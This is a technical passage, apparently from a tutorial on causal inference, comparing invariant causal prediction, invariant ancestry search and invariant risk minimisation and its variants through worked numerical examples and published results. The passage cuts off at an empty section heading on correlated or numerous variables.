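Mogensen and colleagues propose invariant ancestry search (IAS), which looks for ancestors of Y directly. A set is minimally invariant if it is invariant and none of its proper subsets is. IAS returns every variable that belongs to at least one minimally invariant set. These variables are all ancestors of Y, because if a minimally invariant set contained non-ancestors, removing them would leave a smaller invariant set.

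In the clouds example without the storm, the minimally invariant sets are {W} and {X1}, so IAS returns both variables, while ICP returns neither. With unlimited data, no hidden variables and no intervention on Y, IAS returns every variable that ICP returns. It also returns others whenever ICP's output is not itself an invariant set, which can happen even if all the accepted sets share a variable. But IAS returns nothing if the empty set is invariant, because the empty set is then the only minimally invariant set. It also returns nothing if no set is invariant.

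IAS also needs a more powerful test than ICP, because wrongly accepting a set can add variables to the output of IAS but can only remove them from ICP's. When the test wrongly accepts {X2} in environments A and B, ICP returns nothing, while IAS returns {X1, X2} and so counts the gauge as an ancestor of the river. The guarantee that IAS returns only ancestors with probability at least 1 − α therefore holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if the test eventually rejects the sets that could add non-ancestors to the output.

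To reduce the risk, Mogensen and colleagues test the empty set at a much stricter level than other sets, so that IAS returns something only if Y clearly changes between environments. In simulated linear models where the two methods' outputs should differ in theory, IAS's output was closer than ICP's to the true set of ancestors. But with 100 observations, IAS generally returned nothing.

On the yeast data, IAS found 23 pairs of genes, seven of them correct, while the ICP analysis had found eight, six of them correct. The comparison is imperfect because the IAS analysis considered only single genes as explanations and used different thresholds. The criterion for a correct pair may also be too strict for indirect effects, which other genes can dilute. Still, the results give little reason to prefer IAS on data like these.

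### Too many subsets

With p candidate variables, there are 2^p subsets to test. Peters and colleagues applied ICP to data on 13 attributes of 4,739 American pupils, where the target was whether each pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into two environments, those who lived near a four-year college and those who lived further away. ICP tested all 8,192 subsets and accepted 1,565, all of which included the pupil's test score and whether the father had a college degree.

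At a thousand tests per second, checking every subset of 13 variables takes about eight seconds. Thirty variables have about a billion subsets, which would take 12 days to check, and the subsets of 50 variables would take more than 30,000 years. *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (Nguyen and Sabuncu, 2024) describes ICP as difficult to apply beyond about 20 variables.

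Testing small sets first can save time, because the search can stop as soon as the accepted sets have no variable in common. ICP then reaches many empty outputs quickly, but testing in this order doesn't help much when the output isn't empty. To return X1, ICP must reject every set that leaves X1 out, which is half of all candidate sets.

Peters and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- *A size limit.* If Y has at most three parents, only sets of up to three variables need testing. With 30 candidates, that leaves 4,526 sets. If Y has more parents than the limit allows, ICP never tests the true set, and the coverage guarantee no longer applies.
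- *Screening.* A method such as the lasso (a regression that sets many coefficients to zero) first picks a short list from the pooled data, and ICP then searches only that list. If the list includes all the parents with probability at least 1 − α, the coverage is at least 1 − 2α, since either step can fail. At α = 5%, this means 90% instead of 95%.

For each gene in the yeast data, a screening step chose ten candidates, and a limit of three variables per set left 176 sets to test.

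Screening can fail badly when a descendant of Y predicts it accurately. Suppose the gauge's noise variance in A and B is 0.01 instead of 1. The best weight on rainfall is then only about 0.01, and with a few hundred observations a screening step could easily drop rainfall and leave the gauge as the only candidate. The residual variance given X2 is 0.00995 in A and 0.00998 in B, far too close for the test to distinguish. ICP would then reject the empty set, accept {X2} and return the gauge as a cause. Without screening, ICP would also accept {X1} and return nothing.

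### Why no method is fast on every problem

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of features has the same least-squares weights in two environments, with at least one weight different from zero. This holds even when the exact variances and covariances are known, so there is no sampling error. An algorithm that always solved this problem in polynomial time would also give a polynomial-time solution to a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

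The proof turns 3SAT, a known hard problem, into a search for an invariant set. A 3SAT puzzle has k clauses, such as "v1 or not v2 or v5", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true.

1. Each clause can hold in seven ways, since its three parts can be true or false in eight combinations and only "all false" breaks it. The proof creates one feature for each way, plus one extra feature, which makes 7k + 1.
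2. In the first environment, the features are uncorrelated and all have the same relation to Y. Whichever set one picks, the best weights are all 1.
3. In the second environment, the best weights are all 1 only if the set contains the extra feature and exactly one way of satisfying each clause, with no contradictions between them.

Invariant sets therefore correspond one-to-one with solutions to the puzzle. Solving 3SAT stays hard even when a puzzle has at most one solution, so the difficulty doesn't come from having many invariant sets to choose from.

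Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time method can find an invariant set in every problem. Gu and colleagues also rule out fast methods that always get close to an invariant predictor. The problem remains hard when the whole distribution is required to be invariant, and when each feature is correlated with only a few others.

But this result concerns the worst case. The covariances in the proof encode a logic puzzle, and real data may be much easier. Extra assumptions can also reduce the number of tests. If the parents of Y are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, and including any unstable descendant would make the weights change, one can test each variable separately, so 30 variables need 30 tests instead of about a billion.

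### Faster methods and what they give up

**Penalised regression.** Fan and colleagues proposed environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS) in 2024. It adds a penalty to the pooled squared error when the best weights for the chosen variables differ between environments. According to Gu and colleagues, it can estimate the causal weights about as precisely as ordinary regression estimates its own weights, if the environments rule out every unstable feature. A and B don't rule out the gauge, because the weights (1/2, 1/2) have no penalty and a lower error than X1 alone. EILLS should therefore keep the gauge, as IRM does. The exact version of EILLS still searches every subset of variables.

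In 2024, Gu, Fang, Bühlmann and Fan published a neural adversarial method that extends this approach to nonlinear relations. It replaces the yes-or-no choice of whether to include each variable with a continuous approximation, so that gradient descent can do the search. They say this works well in practice, but there is no proof that it reaches the best solution.

Their 2025 paper proposes a penalty that takes less computation and is larger for variables whose predictions vary more between environments. The simplest version calculates each variable's penalty from that variable alone. Between A and C, only the gauge's coefficient changes, so rainfall has no penalty. Increasing the penalty moves the solution gradually from the pooled regression towards X1 alone. The simplest version is guaranteed to find the causal weights only if the parents are uncorrelated, and relaxing that condition takes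 more computation.

**Mixed-integer programming.** In their October 2026 paper on linear models, Zhang and colleagues define a score that measures how far a set is from having the same coefficients and risk in every environment. To test whether a variable is a cause, they find the lowest score among all the sets that exclude it. If that score is high, every invariant set must include the variable. In A and B, the only sets that exclude X1 are the empty set and {X2}. Neither is invariant, so X1 is a cause. The set {X1} is invariant and excludes X2, so the test doesn't show whether X2, the gauge, is a cause.

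This method needs one optimisation per variable instead of one test per subset. The solver represents each variable's inclusion as 0 or 1 and uses branch and bound. Allowing fractional values gives a lower bound on the scores of a whole group of sets, and the solver discards the group if that bound is above the best score found so far. It also reports how far its answer could be from the best one. The worst-case running time is still exponential, as expected from the hardness result. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the method found more causes than ICP at a controlled error rate, partly because ICP's residual tests can miss changes in the coefficients.

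We first need to check that some set has a low score. In A and D no set does, so the same reasoning would lead us to name both rainfall and the gauge as causes.

The paper also gives an estimator for cases where the environments identify all the parents. It returns a single set by minimising the prediction error plus a penalty based on the score.

**Minimum error.** Nguyen and Sabuncu use the fact that no set of non-descendants predicts Y better than Y's parents do. Their method, MMSE-ICP, finds the minimally invariant sets, which contain no descendants, and returns the one with the lowest prediction error. In the clouds example without the storm, the error is 2 for {W} and 1 for {X1}, so the method correctly returns {X1}. It finds all of Y's parents if the environments affect each of them, directly or indirectly, and every invariance test is correct.

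A single wrong test can harm MMSE-ICP more than ICP. When the test wrongly accepts {X2} in A and B, MMSE-ICP returns the gauge, because the gauge's average error is about 0.78 and rainfall's error is 1.

MMSE-ICP still needs an exponential number of tests. A faster version, fastICP, starts with all the variables and removes those that seem to make Y depend on the environment, until the remaining set is invariant. It then removes more variables while the set stays invariant, keeping the prediction error as low as possible. If it removes one variable at a time, it needs fewer than 1,000 tests for 30 variables. However, the first stage uses a heuristic that can remove the wrong variable.

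Of these methods, only the mixed-integer test keeps a version of ICP's error guarantee.

| Method | Limit on false causes |
|---|---|
| EILLS and the neural adversarial method | None unless the environments rule out every unstable feature |
| Cheaper penalty from 2025 | None without the same condition and limits on how the variables are related |
| Mixed-integer test | Yes, in large samples, if Y's equation is linear and unchanged |
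| Mixed-integer estimator | None unless the environments identify the parents |
| MMSE-ICP | None if any invariance test can be wrong |
| fastICP | None if a test can be wrong or the heuristic fails |

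## When invariant risk minimisation keeps the wrong features

ICP usually fails by returning too few variables. IRM always returns a predictor, and a low penalty doesn't prove that the predictor ignores spurious features. IRM kept the gauge because nothing disturbed it between environments A and B. IRM can also keep features that change in every environment.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a classification problem in which the input mixes two kinds of hidden feature:

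- The label y is 1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment.
- The invariant features z_c are normal with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², which are also the same everywhere.
- The environmental features z_e are normal with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², which depend on the environment. There are d_e of them.
- The input x is a function of z_c and z_e from which one could in principle recover both.

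The model fits equally well whether z_c causes y or y causes z_c. Finding z_c therefore makes predictions stable but doesn't prove that z_c is a cause. The analysis assumes unlimited data from each environment, so none of the failures come from small samples.

For example, let y be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The animal's shape is the only invariant feature, with mean y and variance 1. The picture's greenness and brightness also have variance 1, but their means depend on the country.

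| Training country | Mean greenness (cows) | Mean brightness (cows) | Mean of the sum (cows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For camels, the means have the opposite sign. In logistic regression on normally distributed features like these, the best weight on a feature is twice its mean for cows divided by its variance. The best weight on greenness alone is therefore 4 in the first country and 2 in the second, so greenness is not invariant, and neither is brightness. But their sum has variance 2 and a best weight of 3 in both countries.

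A representation that outputs shape and this sum therefore meets IRM's constraint. A classifier that uses both is right on 99% of the training pictures, compared with 84% for shape alone and 98% for the sum alone, so IRM selects this representation. In a new country where the means are −2 and −1, the same classifier is right only 7% of the time.

Adding a third training country, with both means equal to 1, solves the problem. The best weight on the sum is now 2 in one country and 3 in the other two. No other combination of greenness and brightness has the same mean in all three countries, so IRM has to drop both.

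Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general result for inputs that are linear mixtures of the features. Let E be the number of training environments.

- If E is greater than d_e, every non-trivial linear representation that meets the constraint ignores the environmental features, apart from degenerate cases.
- If E is at most d_e and the vectors μ_e are linearly independent, some representation meets the constraint, uses environmental features and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor.

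Building such a representation means finding a combination of environmental features whose best weight is the same in every environment. Each environment adds one equation, and there are d_e coefficients to choose, so a solution exists until the equations outnumber the coefficients. This result is sharper than the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, which doesn't cover the case of too few environments.

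The result also held in a training experiment with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features allowed an accuracy of about 72%, and the environmental ones nearly 100%. With up to six environments, IRM mostly matched ERM and failed when the environmental correlations reversed. With seven or more, it came close to the best invariant predictor, but Rosenfeld and colleagues had to tune λ and the learning rate carefully to stop IRM from collapsing to the ERM solution.

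Nobody knows d_e for a collection of photographs, but it is probably far larger than the number of countries or cameras. A conference talk on *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* says that having more than d_e environments seems unachievable in practice. It suggests that a number proportional to √d_e or log d_e might be enough under the right assumptions, but leaves the question open. For now, the best remedy is to collect environments that differ in as many ways as possible. For example, a few countries that differ in grass, lighting, season and camera help more than ten that differ only in grass.

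### A predictor that changes its behaviour outside the training data

When the input is a nonlinear function of the features, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant on almost all of the training data and acts like ERM elsewhere:

1. Draw a ball around each environment's mean μ_e and another around −μ_e. With variance 1, the radius is √(ε·d_e), where ε is slightly larger than 1.
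2. If an example's environmental features fall inside one of the balls, output only the invariant features.
3. If they fall outside all the balls, output the environmental features too.
4. Use the ERM weights on whatever the representation outputs.

In high dimensions, nearly all samples from a normal distribution lie at a distance of about √d_e from its mean, so nearly all the training examples fall inside the balls. With d_e = 1,000 and ε = 1.5, fewer than one in 30 trillion fall outside, by the bound in the proof, so no realistic training set would contain an example that shows how the predictor behaves there.

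If the mean in a new environment is far enough from all the training means, nearly all the new examples fall outside the balls. The predictor then uses background as much as ERM does. If the correlations have also reversed strongly enough, it is wrong about 97% of the time.

A larger λ doesn't reliably prevent this. If p is the fraction of training examples outside the balls, using the background there reduces the risk by an amount roughly proportional to p, while the penalty is at most proportional to p². When p is tiny, λ would have to be enormous for the penalty to outweigh that reduction.

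This proof establishes that such a predictor exists but leaves open whether gradient descent would find it. A network would have to learn to recognise and ignore familiar backgrounds while still using unfamiliar ones, which seems unlikely to happen by chance. But a network's behaviour far from its training data is hard to predict, and the IRM penalty does not constrain it.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise them. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, every combination of digit and colour in the test environment also occurs in training, but in different proportions. IRM seems most useful for problems like this.

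Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM would do as well as IRM if the training environments covered the whole feature space. ERM fails on Colored MNIST despite the overlap, which is a reason to doubt that this holds in general. In their talk, they suggest limiting the complexity of Φ as a possible fix, but give no method or guarantee.

### A zero penalty without invariance

The IRMv1 penalty checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by one number would lower the risk. A predictor can pass this check in every environment without being invariant. Kamath and colleagues show this with a two-bit version of Colored MNIST:

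- Y, the label, is 1 or −1 with equal probability.
- X1, the digit, equals Y, except that it is flipped with probability α.
- X2, the colour, equals Y, except that it is flipped with probability β, which depends on the environment.

With the original numbers (α = 0.25, β = 0.1 and 0.2), IRMv1 with a very large λ finds the predictor that uses only the digit. The failure occurs when α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 and 0.25, which makes the digit the better feature in both environments.

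Take squared error and a linear predictor w1·X1 + w2·X2. Let a = 1 − 2α, which is 0.8, and b = 1 − 2β, which is 0.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. The penalty is zero if

w1² + w2² + 2·w1·w2·a·b = w1·a + w2·b

in both environments. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

2·w1·w2·a = w2

so either w2 = 0 or w1 = 1/(2a) = 0.625. The case w2 = 0 gives the zero predictor and the correct one, 0.8·X1. In the other case, substituting w1 back gives w2 = ±0.33, and these two solutions use the colour. The table compares the relevant predictors, including in a test environment with β = 0.9.

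| Predictor | Weights (digit, colour) | Risk at β = 0.2 | Risk at β = 0.25 | Risk at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.625, 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Digit only | 0.8, 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Always zero | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

IRMv1 selects the zero-penalty solution with the lowest training risk, and this solution relies on colour more than the ERM solution does. Increasing λ moves the result smoothly from the ERM solution to the IRMv1 solution, so a stronger penalty makes the result worse.

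(The paper reports half the squared error. Its figure for ERM in the test environment, 0.28, should be 0.30 by this calculation, but the ranking is the same.)

This happens because two errors cancel. When the digit and colour agree, the predictor is overconfident. It outputs ±0.96, while the true mean of Y is ±0.95 in the first environment and ±0.93 in the second. When they disagree, it is underconfident, with an output of ±0.29 against a true mean of ±0.38 or ±0.50. Scaling all the outputs up slightly would reduce the underconfidence but increase the overconfidence. The effects on the loss cancel, so its derivative with respect to the scale is exactly zero.

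Adding environments doesn't help here. Kamath and colleagues prove that any two different values of β already determine all the solutions, and IRMv1 still returns the same wrong one as long as every β is below about 0.28. With squared error, the extra solutions exist whenever α is below 0.146 or above 0.854. A similar failure occurs with the logistic loss when α is below about 0.077.

The original IRM constraint rules out the wrong solutions because it allows any function as the final predictor. Such a predictor could correct ±0.96 and ±0.29 separately, and it would need different corrections in the two environments. The wrong solutions therefore get through only when the final predictor is restricted to multiplication. A richer final predictor would exclude them in principle, but the penalty would then have no simple formula.

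The failure was milder in neural networks. Across 100 runs with random settings on a Colored MNIST task with these probabilities, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 did clearly worse than ERM in a variant where colour was the invariant feature and the network processed digit and colour in separate branches. On the original Colored MNIST task, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM.

#### Sensitivity to sampling

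Exact invariance is also fragile in finite samples. Kamath and colleagues take three environments with α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then change the probabilities slightly to imitate sampling error. The α values become 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, and the β values change by at most 0.005.

The best weight on the digit alone is now 0.51 in one environment, 0.49 in another and 0.498 in the third. No non-zero weight is best in all three, so the digit no longer meets the constraint exactly. Only the predictor that always outputs zero does.

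IRMv1 allows small violations of the invariance constraint, so with a moderate λ it gives nearly the same result on the exact and the perturbed environments. As λ increases, its solution on the perturbed environments switches abruptly to the zero predictor. This suggests that λ should be larger for larger datasets and that setting it as high as possible is a mistake. Kamath and colleagues suggest allowing the final predictor's risk to exceed the minimum by a small ε in each environment, but describe a practical version as an open problem.

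### Right invariance, wrong predictor

Several invariant predictors can satisfy even the full IRM constraint, and the one with the lowest training risk may not be the best in other environments. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, X1 and X2 each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the mean of Y is 0.3·X1 given X1 alone and 0.3·X2 given X2 alone. The relation between Y and the pair changes across environments, so IRM can use only one of the two features.

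X1 is zero a third of the time in every environment, while the frequency of zeros in X2 varies. If X2 is rarely zero in training, it predicts slightly better there and IRM selects it. X2 is then useless in a new environment where it is almost always zero, although the relation IRM found still holds. A predictor using X1 would still have a risk of 0.94 there, compared with 1 for predicting nothing.

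One could require the joint distribution of the prediction and the label to be the same in every environment. This would select X1, but Kamath and colleagues consider it too strict for many problems. For example, no non-trivial predictor can meet it if label frequencies differ between environments.

#### Fully and partly informative features

In a more common case, the invariant features contain all the information the input has about the label. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call such features fully informative in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. If the rest of the input adds information about the label, the invariant features are partly informative.

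In the running example, rainfall is only partly informative, and the gauge adds information because it also reflects the river's own noise. In Colored MNIST, the digit is only partly informative, and the colour adds information because it depends on the final label, including the random flips. Without the flips, the digit is fully informative. Ahuja and colleagues report that IRM then did no better than ERM, and argue that most human-labelled datasets are of this type. For example, a person labelling a clear photograph of a cow looks at the animal and ignores the grass.

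It may seem that a fully informative feature should make the problem easier, and in linear regression it does. If the river had no noise of its own, ERM would put all its weight on rainfall. Classification is different because many classifiers can have zero error. Their example, with cows and backgrounds added here, has two binary features:

- *Shape* is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and always equals the label.
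- *Background* equals shape with a probability above one half that depends on the environment.

The rule "predict cow if shape + background/2 is above 3/4" is right for all four combinations of shape and background, so it has zero error in every environment, however likely each combination is. No final predictor could improve on it, so it meets IRM's constraint when the loss is classification error. But it predicts a cow when shown a camel in front of a background with a value of 2, greener than any in training, because the sum is then 1.

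Adding environments can't reveal the mistake as long as the backgrounds are all 0 or 1. The rule that uses only shape is also invariant and has the same error, so the IRM objective doesn't favour it.

Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation keeps about the input. In this example, shape alone takes two values and carries 1 bit. Shape + background/2 takes four values and carries about 1.47 bits if the background matches the shape 90% of the time, so the bottleneck favours shape alone. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining the bottleneck with invariance can work for both fully and partly informative features, provided the feature values in training and test environments overlap enough.

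This repair addresses the theory, but it relies on a preference for simple representations. The training data are equally consistent with the label depending on shape + background/2, in which case the bottleneck would choose the wrong rule. Ahuja and colleagues prove that some such restriction is unavoidable. In linear classification, no algorithm can guarantee good predictions in new environments if the invariant features can take values outside the range seen in training.

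### Failures in training

#### Collapse to a constant

The zero predictor can trap training in neural networks as well as in the running example. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trained networks with IRMv1 on three image classification tasks. The average loss was 0.69 on all three, in both training and test environments. This is ln 2, the cross-entropy of giving every picture a probability of 50%. Delaying the penalty until later in training didn't prevent this.

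On the original Colored MNIST, the loss was 0.69 in every environment, but the accuracy was 73% in training and 23% in the test environment. A constant predictor would be right about half the time in both.

A short calculation offers an explanation. Suppose that the network outputs k or −k depending on the colour, where k is close to zero. Since the colour is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, the objective differs from that of the zero predictor by about

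−0.7·k + 0.25·λ·k²

which is smallest at k = 1.4/λ. With λ = 10,000, the outputs are ±0.00014 and the predicted probabilities barely differ from 50%. The loss is therefore 0.69, but the sign of the output still follows the colour, which gives high accuracy in training and very low accuracy in the test environment.

The penalty also does little in this region to move training from colour to digit. The best predictor of this size that uses only colour improves on the zero predictor by about 0.49/λ, compared with about 0.50/λ for the best one that uses only the digit.

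Huh and Baidya replaced the penalty method with an augmented Lagrangian, which keeps the squared penalty at a moderate weight of around 10 and adds a term for each constraint. Each term's weight grows while its constraint remains violated, so the method can enforce the constraints without an extreme λ. The table below gives some of their test results on two versions of Colored MNIST. The oracle is ERM trained on data in which the colour is uncorrelated with the label.

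| Method | Loss, 25% of labels flipped | Accuracy (%) | Loss, 10% of labels flipped | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.44 | 10 | 0.73 | 80 |
| IRMv1, penalty method | 0.69 | 23 | 0.69 | 52 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.69 | 66 | 0.47 | 91 |
| Oracle | 0.58 | 74 | 0.24 | 94 |

Accuracy improved greatly, but the change fixes only the optimisation. In the version with 10% of labels flipped, IRMv1's loss was 0.17 in training and 0.47 in the test environment, so the network still used the colour. This resembles the two-bit example above, where a predictor that mixes the two features has zero penalty.

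Accuracy can fail to show that a predictor uses the wrong features. In the two-bit example, the outputs of the ERM, IRMv1 and digit-only predictors all have the same sign as the digit, so all three are right 90% of the time, whatever happens to the colour. Their outputs differ only in size, so it helps to compare loss as well as accuracy between environments.

#### Dependence on λ

With a large λ, gradient descent can miss the right solution even when it exists. In a small regression problem with one invariant and one spurious feature, Huh and Baidya started IRMv1 from several initial weights with λ = 50,000, and most runs ended at a wrong solution.

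Kamath and colleagues kept λ at 1 for the first 50 to 250 of the 501 training steps, then raised it to a random value between 100 and 1,000,000. They found no principled way of choosing λ in the literature. Training the same network with several values of λ and several seeds at least shows how much the result depends on these choices. If the loss suddenly jumps to 0.69 as λ increases, the network has probably collapsed.

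#### Memorising the training labels

A network large enough to fit every training label can bring the penalty to zero, or close to it, while still using spurious features. With squared error, the derivative in the penalty is zero in every environment if the predictions equal the training labels. With cross-entropy, it approaches zero as the predicted probabilities approach the labels. Once the penalty is zero, increasing λ has no effect.

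In Colored MNIST, a network could classify most pictures by colour and memorise the exceptions. Its training loss and penalty would both be close to zero, but it would still classify new pictures by colour. Splitting each minibatch in two, as in the training loop described earlier, wouldn't help, because the network would have memorised the exceptions in both halves.

If the penalty is much larger on new pictures from the training environments than on the training pictures, the network has probably memorised the labels. A smaller network, stronger regularisation or stopping earlier may keep the penalty informative. These measures help with overfitting, but they don't change the gap between IRMv1 and IRM or remove the need for enough environments.

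### Replacing the IRMv1 penalty

Several later methods change the condition itself. REx, for example, penalises the variance of the risks across environments. In the two-bit example, the mixed solution has a risk of 0.30 in one environment and 0.33 in the other, while the digit-only predictor has a risk of 0.36 in both. A large enough REx penalty therefore favours the digit-only predictor.

Huh and Baidya propose MRI, which requires the average prediction for a given label to be the same in every environment, whereas IRM requires this of the average label for a given prediction. MRI's practical form requires the average of the prediction times the label to be equal in every environment. For the two-bit predictor, this average is w1·a + w2·b, which can be equal for two different values of b only if w2 is zero.

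This condition is linear for a linear predictor, so MRI with squared error has no false local minima and is also easier to optimise. On the Colored MNIST task with 10% of labels flipped, MRI with an augmented Lagrangian had a test loss of 0.29, much closer to the oracle's 0.24 than IRMv1's loss was. Its accuracy was 90%, about the same as IRMv1's.

The following table shows what these methods lose in the running example. Each entry gives the weights that minimise the total risk among linear predictors that meet the method's condition exactly. The correct weights for the river environments are (1, 0).

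| Environments | IRMv1 | REx | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B (rainfall changes) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| A, C (gauge noise changes) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.29) |
| A, D (river noise changes) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Two-bit example, α = 0.1 | (0.625, 0.33) | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) |

REx fails on A and D because the risk of predicting from rainfall rises from 1 to 4 when the river becomes noisier. The gauge alone has a risk of 1 in both, so REx puts all the weight on the gauge. MRI assumes that the distributions of the label and the invariant features stay the same, which isn't true of A and B. They do stay the same between A and C, but so does the covariance between the gauge and the river, so the MRI condition rules out nothing and MRI returns the ERM predictor.

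Both methods still need many environments. The linear theorem for MRI requires more environments than there are spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their counterexamples also apply to REx, though in the linear case this requires an additional condition, such as equal variances. In the example with greenness and brightness, the predictor that uses their sum has the same risk in both countries, so REx would accept it too.

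## Reading the output: which method is easier to interpret

ICP returns a short list of named variables, while IRM returns a trained predictor. For data in named columns, ICP's output is usually easier to interpret, mainly because ICP attaches an error rate to the claim that a variable is a cause and leaves out any variable for which the data can't support that claim. The names matter less, since a linear IRM model has them too. For images, ICP is of little use unless another method first turns the pixels into meaningful variables.

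A model that is easy to read can still mislead people about causes. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Causality for Machine Learning* (2020), a report from a software company's research group, gives the example of a bank whose small loans default more often than its large ones. If small businesses fail more often and ask for smaller loans, loan size predicts default without causing it, and making the loans larger wouldn't reduce defaults.

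Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, tested two kinds of readable model, decision trees and short lists of yes-or-no rules. In their simulated data, the target is 1 when two binary causes are both 1, with 5% of the results flipped, and an effect of the target predicts it better than the causes do. Neither kind of model relied on the causes alone in any of the 100 runs at each setting. ICP did so in at least 96% of runs with up to five irrelevant variables, but in only 9% with six and none with seven, probably because its tests lost power.

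### What ICP's output contains and IRM's lacks

In environments A and B of the running example, ICP returns rainfall, which a hydrologist can recognise and measure. The coefficient on a selected feature is the effect of changing that parent while the other parents stay fixed. For rainfall, the interval runs from about 0.47 to 1.03 because the two accepted sets give different coefficients. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs therefore go a little too far when they write that one can interpret a model built on ICP's selected features causally, with a high coefficient meaning a high causal effect.

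If ICP's assumptions hold, it selects a false cause with probability at most α. Peters and colleagues call this error control their method's key advantage, but they were comparing it with regression and graph-search algorithms, four years before IRM existed. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) says that ICP gives high-probability guarantees about the target's parents, whereas IRM doesn't explicitly assume that the inputs are distinct causal variables. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) hypothesises that IRM's features depend only on causally related variables.

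The list of rejected sets also shows why ICP selected a variable. ICP keeps rainfall because both sets without it are rejected, since the river's variance and its slope on the gauge reading both change between A and B. Anyone who doubts that rainfall is a cause has to explain these two changes another way, for example by arguing that the environments acted on the river directly. The p-value that Kook and colleagues report for each variable is the largest p-value among the sets that omit that variable.

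ICP can also leave it undetermined whether a variable is a cause. It omits the gauge because A and B aren't enough to determine whether the gauge moves the river. Bühlmann describes this as handling identifiability automatically, since the analyst doesn't need to work out in advance which causes can be identified from the data. He also claims that methods of this kind have a better "causal-oriented" interpretation than standard regression and machine learning.

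Given the same data, IRM returns the predictor (X1 + X2)/2. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs say that we learn nothing about the causal graph from IRM, and that its benefit is better prediction in new environments. The way IRM defines its output creates two further obstacles to interpretation.

The first is that the split into a representation and a final predictor is not unique. In A and B, all of these pairs meet IRM's constraint and give the same predictions:

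- Φ = (X1, X2) and w = (1/2, 1/2)
- Φ = (X1 + X2, X1 − X2) and w = (1/2, 0)
- Φ = (X1 + X2)/2 and w = 1

Someone inspecting the first pair would report that rainfall and the gauge are equally important features, while someone inspecting the second would report that the sum matters and the difference doesn't. This problem affects claims about individual hidden features, but not claims about the predictor as a whole. IRMv1 fixes w at 1, but the network's hidden layers remain just as arbitrary.

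The other obstacle is that IRM has nothing like α. One could retrain the model on resampled data to see how much the weights vary, but in A and B the weight on the gauge would stay close to 1/2. That stability would not show that the gauge is a cause.

### Reading a real output: the college data

Peters and colleagues used their college data on 4,739 pupils to ask which of 13 attributes affect whether a pupil earns a bachelor's degree. The attributes include gender, race, family income and achievement test scores. They split the data into two environments at the median distance from a four-year college, 10 miles.

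The test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets. It rejected the empty set, because the share of pupils with a degree differs between the two groups. Only two of the 90% confidence intervals exclude zero, those for the test score, which has a positive effect, and for having a father without a college degree, which has a negative effect.

A variable's interval can exclude zero only if the variable belongs to every accepted set. The invariance test rejected all 6,144 sets that leave out the test score, the father's education or both, and accepted about three quarters of the 2,048 sets that contain both. The evidence for these two causes is therefore that no combination of attributes that leaves out either one could account for the difference between pupils near a college and pupils further away.

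| Claim | Does the output support it? |
|---|---|
| A better test score and a father with a degree each make a bachelor's degree more likely, other causes being equal | Yes, if the assumptions hold |
| These are the only two causes | No, because ICP limits false causes but not missed ones |
| Family income has no effect | No, because an interval that includes zero only means that some accepted set is compatible with no effect |
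| The test score matters more than the father's education | No, because the two are in different units and each interval combines 1,565 models |
| Distance to college has no direct effect on getting a degree | No, because the analysis assumes this |

If each test and interval has a level of 90%, α is 10%. The chance of naming any false cause is then at most 10%, and the chance that the intervals contain all the true coefficients is at least 80%.

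A variable unrelated to all the others would appear in about half of the accepted sets, because adding or removing it doesn't affect whether a set is invariant. The share of accepted sets that include a variable is therefore not the probability that it is a cause.

The split by distance is the most doubtful part of the analysis. Peters and colleagues point out that the degree can't influence the distance to a college, because the distance comes first. But distance could still influence the degree directly, for example because a pupil who lives near a college can save on rent by staying at home. In that case the true causes among the attributes needn't form an invariant set, and the limit on false causes no longer applies. A large direct effect would probably have made the test reject every set, so the 1,565 accepted sets are some reassurance, but the test could miss a small one.

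The test score could also be a proxy for something that nobody recorded. Suppose that schools near colleges prepare their pupils better, and that preparation improves both the score and the chance of a degree, while the score itself has no effect. No set of recorded attributes is then exactly invariant, but the score might track preparation so closely that ICP's invariance test can't detect the violation. ICP would return the score, but coaching pupils for the test would not improve their chance of a degree. Peters and colleagues call the effect of the score plausible, but they offer the analysis only as an example of a possible application, because the truth is difficult to verify.

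### Correlated or numerous variables

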